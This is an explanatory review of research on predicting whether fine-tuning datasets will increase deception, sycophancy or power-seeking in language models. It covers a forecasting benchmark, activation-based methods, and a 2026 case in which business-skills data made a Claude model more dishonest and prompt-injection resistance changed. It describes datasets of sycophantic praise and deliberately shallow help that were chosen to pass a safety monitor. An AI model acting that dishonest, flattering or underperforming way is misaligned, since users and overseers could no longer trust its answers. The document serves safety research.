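*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest test so far of whether anyone can predict harmful spillover before training. Each question specifies a target model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception, sycophancy or power-seeking. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will meaningfully increase that failure. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

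Ten of the datasets each show one type of failure in one field. In one, the assistant praises flawed business plans, and in another it gives needlessly shallow help with code. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that a GPT-5 safety monitor did not flag. Six datasets contain sound answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public collections of training conversations, and some of these have flawed examples mixed in, making up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

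To measure a failure, the team gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, and sampled 20 responses to each question. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and also exceeded a threshold for that model and failure:

threshold = μ + Kσ

Here μ is the average change after fine-tuning on the six sound datasets, σ is the standard deviation of those changes, and K is a multiplier chosen for each model to keep false alarms rare. For example, if harmless training raises deception by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2, the threshold is 1 point. A rise of 0.8 points would not count, even if statistically significant, because harmless data could also cause it.

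For the final test, Chen and colleagues held out nine datasets and the five most capable models, so each of the 426 test questions combined a new model with new data. The failure increased in 95 of them, or 22%.

#### The four signals

Chen and colleagues' own forecaster combines four numbers:

- **Base rate:** how often this type of failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, on a scale from 0 to 100.
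- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failures.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the target model chose the misaligned answers before training.

Coherence and breadth come from reading the data. An agent based on GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some examples, and scores the dataset five times for each failure. Logistic regression turns the four signals into a probability p:

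log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate + 2.40 × breadth − 0.50 × coherence − 0.19 × prior tendency

Each signal is measured in standard deviations above or below its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation higher, the right-hand side becomes −0.07 and the forecast rises to 48%.

Breadth is the maximum of the coherence scores and correlates with coherence at 0.97, so the regression cannot separate the two well. The negative weight on coherence therefore does not mean that coherent data are safer, and leaving coherence out did not change the accuracy. Breadth also correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure types a dataset caused, which fits the view that a general bad character spreads more than any particular fault.

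#### Accuracy and baselines

The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. It classified 70% of questions correctly on a test in which the failure increased in exactly half of them.

The 17 language models that Chen and colleagues simply prompted for a probability did much worse. Each saw 100 training examples, a description of the target model and the criterion for an increase. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than chance, to 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse still, at 0.45. The team showed two models more than 100 examples, but this did not help.

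GPT-5.6 Sol's strong results in Ye and colleagues' study came from a different task, so they don't necessarily conflict with this finding. In that study, the model had to identify which effect each dataset had, given that every dataset had one. Here, it had to predict whether the effect would be large enough to count, which is what most developers need to know first.

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four signals, its AUROC rose to 0.785, which closed most of the gap. Its probabilities were still poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206 with the signals, worse than the 0.173 it would have scored by always answering 22%. The regression scored 0.134.

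Prompted forecasters also did better when they could see what the same dataset had done to less capable models. Their AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.76, and most of the improvement came from the first such model. As in the study of value training, a developer may learn more from one small fine-tuning run than from asking a frontier model to guess.

#### Where the forecasts fail

Some of the AUROC of 0.80 comes from knowing which failures are common, not from the data. The table shows how accuracy changes with the signals the forecaster uses. The last column compares only questions about the same type of failure, as a developer screening datasets for deception would. The full forecaster scores 0.797 in the table because the team fitted it to slightly less data.

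| Signals | Reads the dataset | AUROC | AUROC within one type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | No | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | No | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| All four | Yes | 0.797 | 0.792 |

The base rate alone forecasts better than every prompted model, even though it cannot distinguish between datasets. Reading the data improves forecasts by about 0.09 within one type of failure, but it does not help predict which models and failures a given dataset will affect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model.

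The nine held-out datasets also have limited variety. Six come from one collection of conversations, UltraChat, some with sycophantic examples added. The others are the sycophantic business advice, the shallow coding help and a set of sound health answers. When the team repeated the test with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. On an earlier validation set, with new data but familiar models, the AUROC was 0.92. The AUROC on a new kind of dataset could therefore be well below or above 0.80.

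Some questions do not test spillover. In one multiple-choice question about sycophancy, a user wants praise for putting all their savings into high-risk investments. A model trained to praise bad business plans could fail this question by doing almost exactly what it was trained to do. The questions also measure which answer a model picks from a list, not what it writes.

Chen and colleagues used their signals to filter 1,000 UltraChat conversations and removed 244. Filtering reduced the average increase in misaligned choices across 15 types of failure in all four models they compared. In GPT-4.1, however, the increase fell only from 1.28 to 1.17 percentage points, while removing 244 conversations at random reduced it to 0.73. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering had no clear advantage over leaving the data unfiltered.

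Filtering worked better when there was more to remove. When sycophantic examples made up 10% of the data, it reduced the increase by 26% in one model and 59% in another. But low effort is hard to recognise from an answer alone. In a separate test, a classifier found 2% of the deliberately shallow coding answers without the signals and only 21% with them.

### Whether internal signals beat reading the data

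None of these studies shows that internal signals forecast harmful spillover better than a capable model that reads the data. Chen and colleagues could not run the injection method because it needs activations and many of their test models are proprietary. They offer the prior tendency as the closest substitute, with an AUROC of 0.41 on its own. It is a poor substitute because it measures the model's answers before training and contains no information about the dataset, so its low AUROC is little evidence about how well activations would forecast spillover.

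Wang and colleagues compared injection with having a model read the data. GPT-4o read the preference datasets and detected none of the four hidden preferences, while injection predicted three of them correctly in Qwen3-14B. But the team had used people and language models to remove anything from the datasets that a reader might notice. The result therefore shows that activations can contain information a reader would miss in the text, but it doesn't show that activations would be more useful on ordinary data. GPT-4o is also a much weaker reader than the models in the later studies.

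The study of value training is similarly incomplete, because none of its five methods had a language model read the examples and make a forecast. Kowal and colleagues compared ways of ranking flawed examples, but they also didn't test a language model that read the examples.

According to Chen and colleagues, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, June 2026) uses probes and sparse autoencoders to predict which behaviours preference training will induce, then adjusts what the model learns from the data. Chen and colleagues see this as complementing their own method, which doesn't need access to activations. A signal from inside the model that can change the outcome of training could be useful even if a reader of the data could forecast that outcome equally well.

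Two findings suggest that internal signals could improve predictions made from reading the dataset. In the training portion of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from particular combinations of model and dataset. Some of this is noise, but a reader who knows little about the model cannot predict any of the rest. Ye and colleagues also found that effects depend more on the model when they are harder to identify by reading the data. The effect appeared in all five other models tested 84% of the time when all three AI readers had identified the dataset's target behaviour, and 53% of the time when none had. Measuring activations in the exact model that a developer plans to train is most likely to help when the effect depends on the model.

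### The business-skills data for Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic encountered this problem in practice in 2026. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, it found that some of the training data, meant to teach business skills, had made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues describe these data as looking like ordinary training data with no connection to honesty. Anthropic left this part of the training out of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with related training in resisting adversarial agents.

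Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much more honest than Opus 4.7, with a tenfold reduction in overconfidence in one evaluation, but that other abilities declined. In a simulation of running a vending-machine business for a year, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992, both at their highest effort setting. Opus 4.8 was also easier to mislead with prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In one test of controlling a computer, the success rate of single attacks without extra safeguards rose from 0.46% to 7.14%, although Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in a web browser better.

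The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that removing this training made the model less resistant to attacks. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one dataset.

The case shows why a forecast needs more than a warning. Leaving out a dataset has a cost V, the value of the skills it would have taught. Keeping it has an expected cost of p × L, where p is the probability of harmful spillover and L is the damage it would do. On these terms, a developer should leave the data out if

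p > V / L

If the damage would be five times the value of the skills, the cutoff is 20%. A developer would keep the average dataset in the example above, forecast at 12%, and drop the one forecast at 48%. This only works if the probabilities are accurate. A forecaster that ranks datasets well but gives unreliable probabilities, like GPT-5.6 Sol with the four signals, could still lead to bad decisions.

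Nobody has shown that any of these methods would have caught the problem in Opus 4.7. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on single datasets of 1,000 examples, but a commercial model goes through several kinds of training on many datasets. To get a warning about dishonesty, someone would also have had to ask a forecaster about it or rely on an open-ended reading, and such readings fully identified the target in only 19% of cases.

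### The methods side by side

The accuracy figures below come from different tasks, so they are comparable only within the same study. We also give the reported time for each method, or the work it requires where no time is available.

| Method | Input | Cost | Accuracy | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 10 to 150 examples and eight options | 2.6 minutes per dataset | 21% strict (chance 12.5%), 63% lenient (chance 50%) | The datasets' effects; no fitting |
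| GPT-5.6 Sol as reader | Whole dataset and eight options | One prompt per forecast | 57% strict, 86% lenient | The datasets' effects; earlier AI guesses influenced the choice of datasets |
| Vector filter | Activations on training answers | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples | Ranks examples; fails on some distant topics | Nothing; retraining checked the rankings |
| Projection difference | Activations on training answers and the model's own answers | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples | Ranks examples; less reliable on distant topics | Nothing; retraining checked the rankings |
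| Concept Influence | Gradients from the fine-tuned model | 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus the inverse Hessian | Best ranking on four flawed datasets | Nothing; requires training first |
| Injecting average activations | Activations on training data, and test questions | 449 to 708 seconds for the panda data | Right direction for three of four preferences in Qwen3-14B; 23% forecast against 63% actual in Qwen2.5-32B | Nothing; the team chose the strength by its results |
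| Prompted frontier models | 100 examples and a description of the target model | One prompt per forecast | AUROC 0.48 to 0.65 | Five models and nine datasets |
| Prompted models with weaker models' results | The same, plus outcomes in weaker models | Fine-tuning at least one weaker model | AUROC 0.72 to 0.76 | Five models, but not the datasets |
| Four signals and logistic regression | An AI report on the data, base rates and the target model's earlier answers | One report per dataset, five scores per failure, and 154 earlier fine-tuning runs | AUROC 0.80 | Five models and nine datasets |
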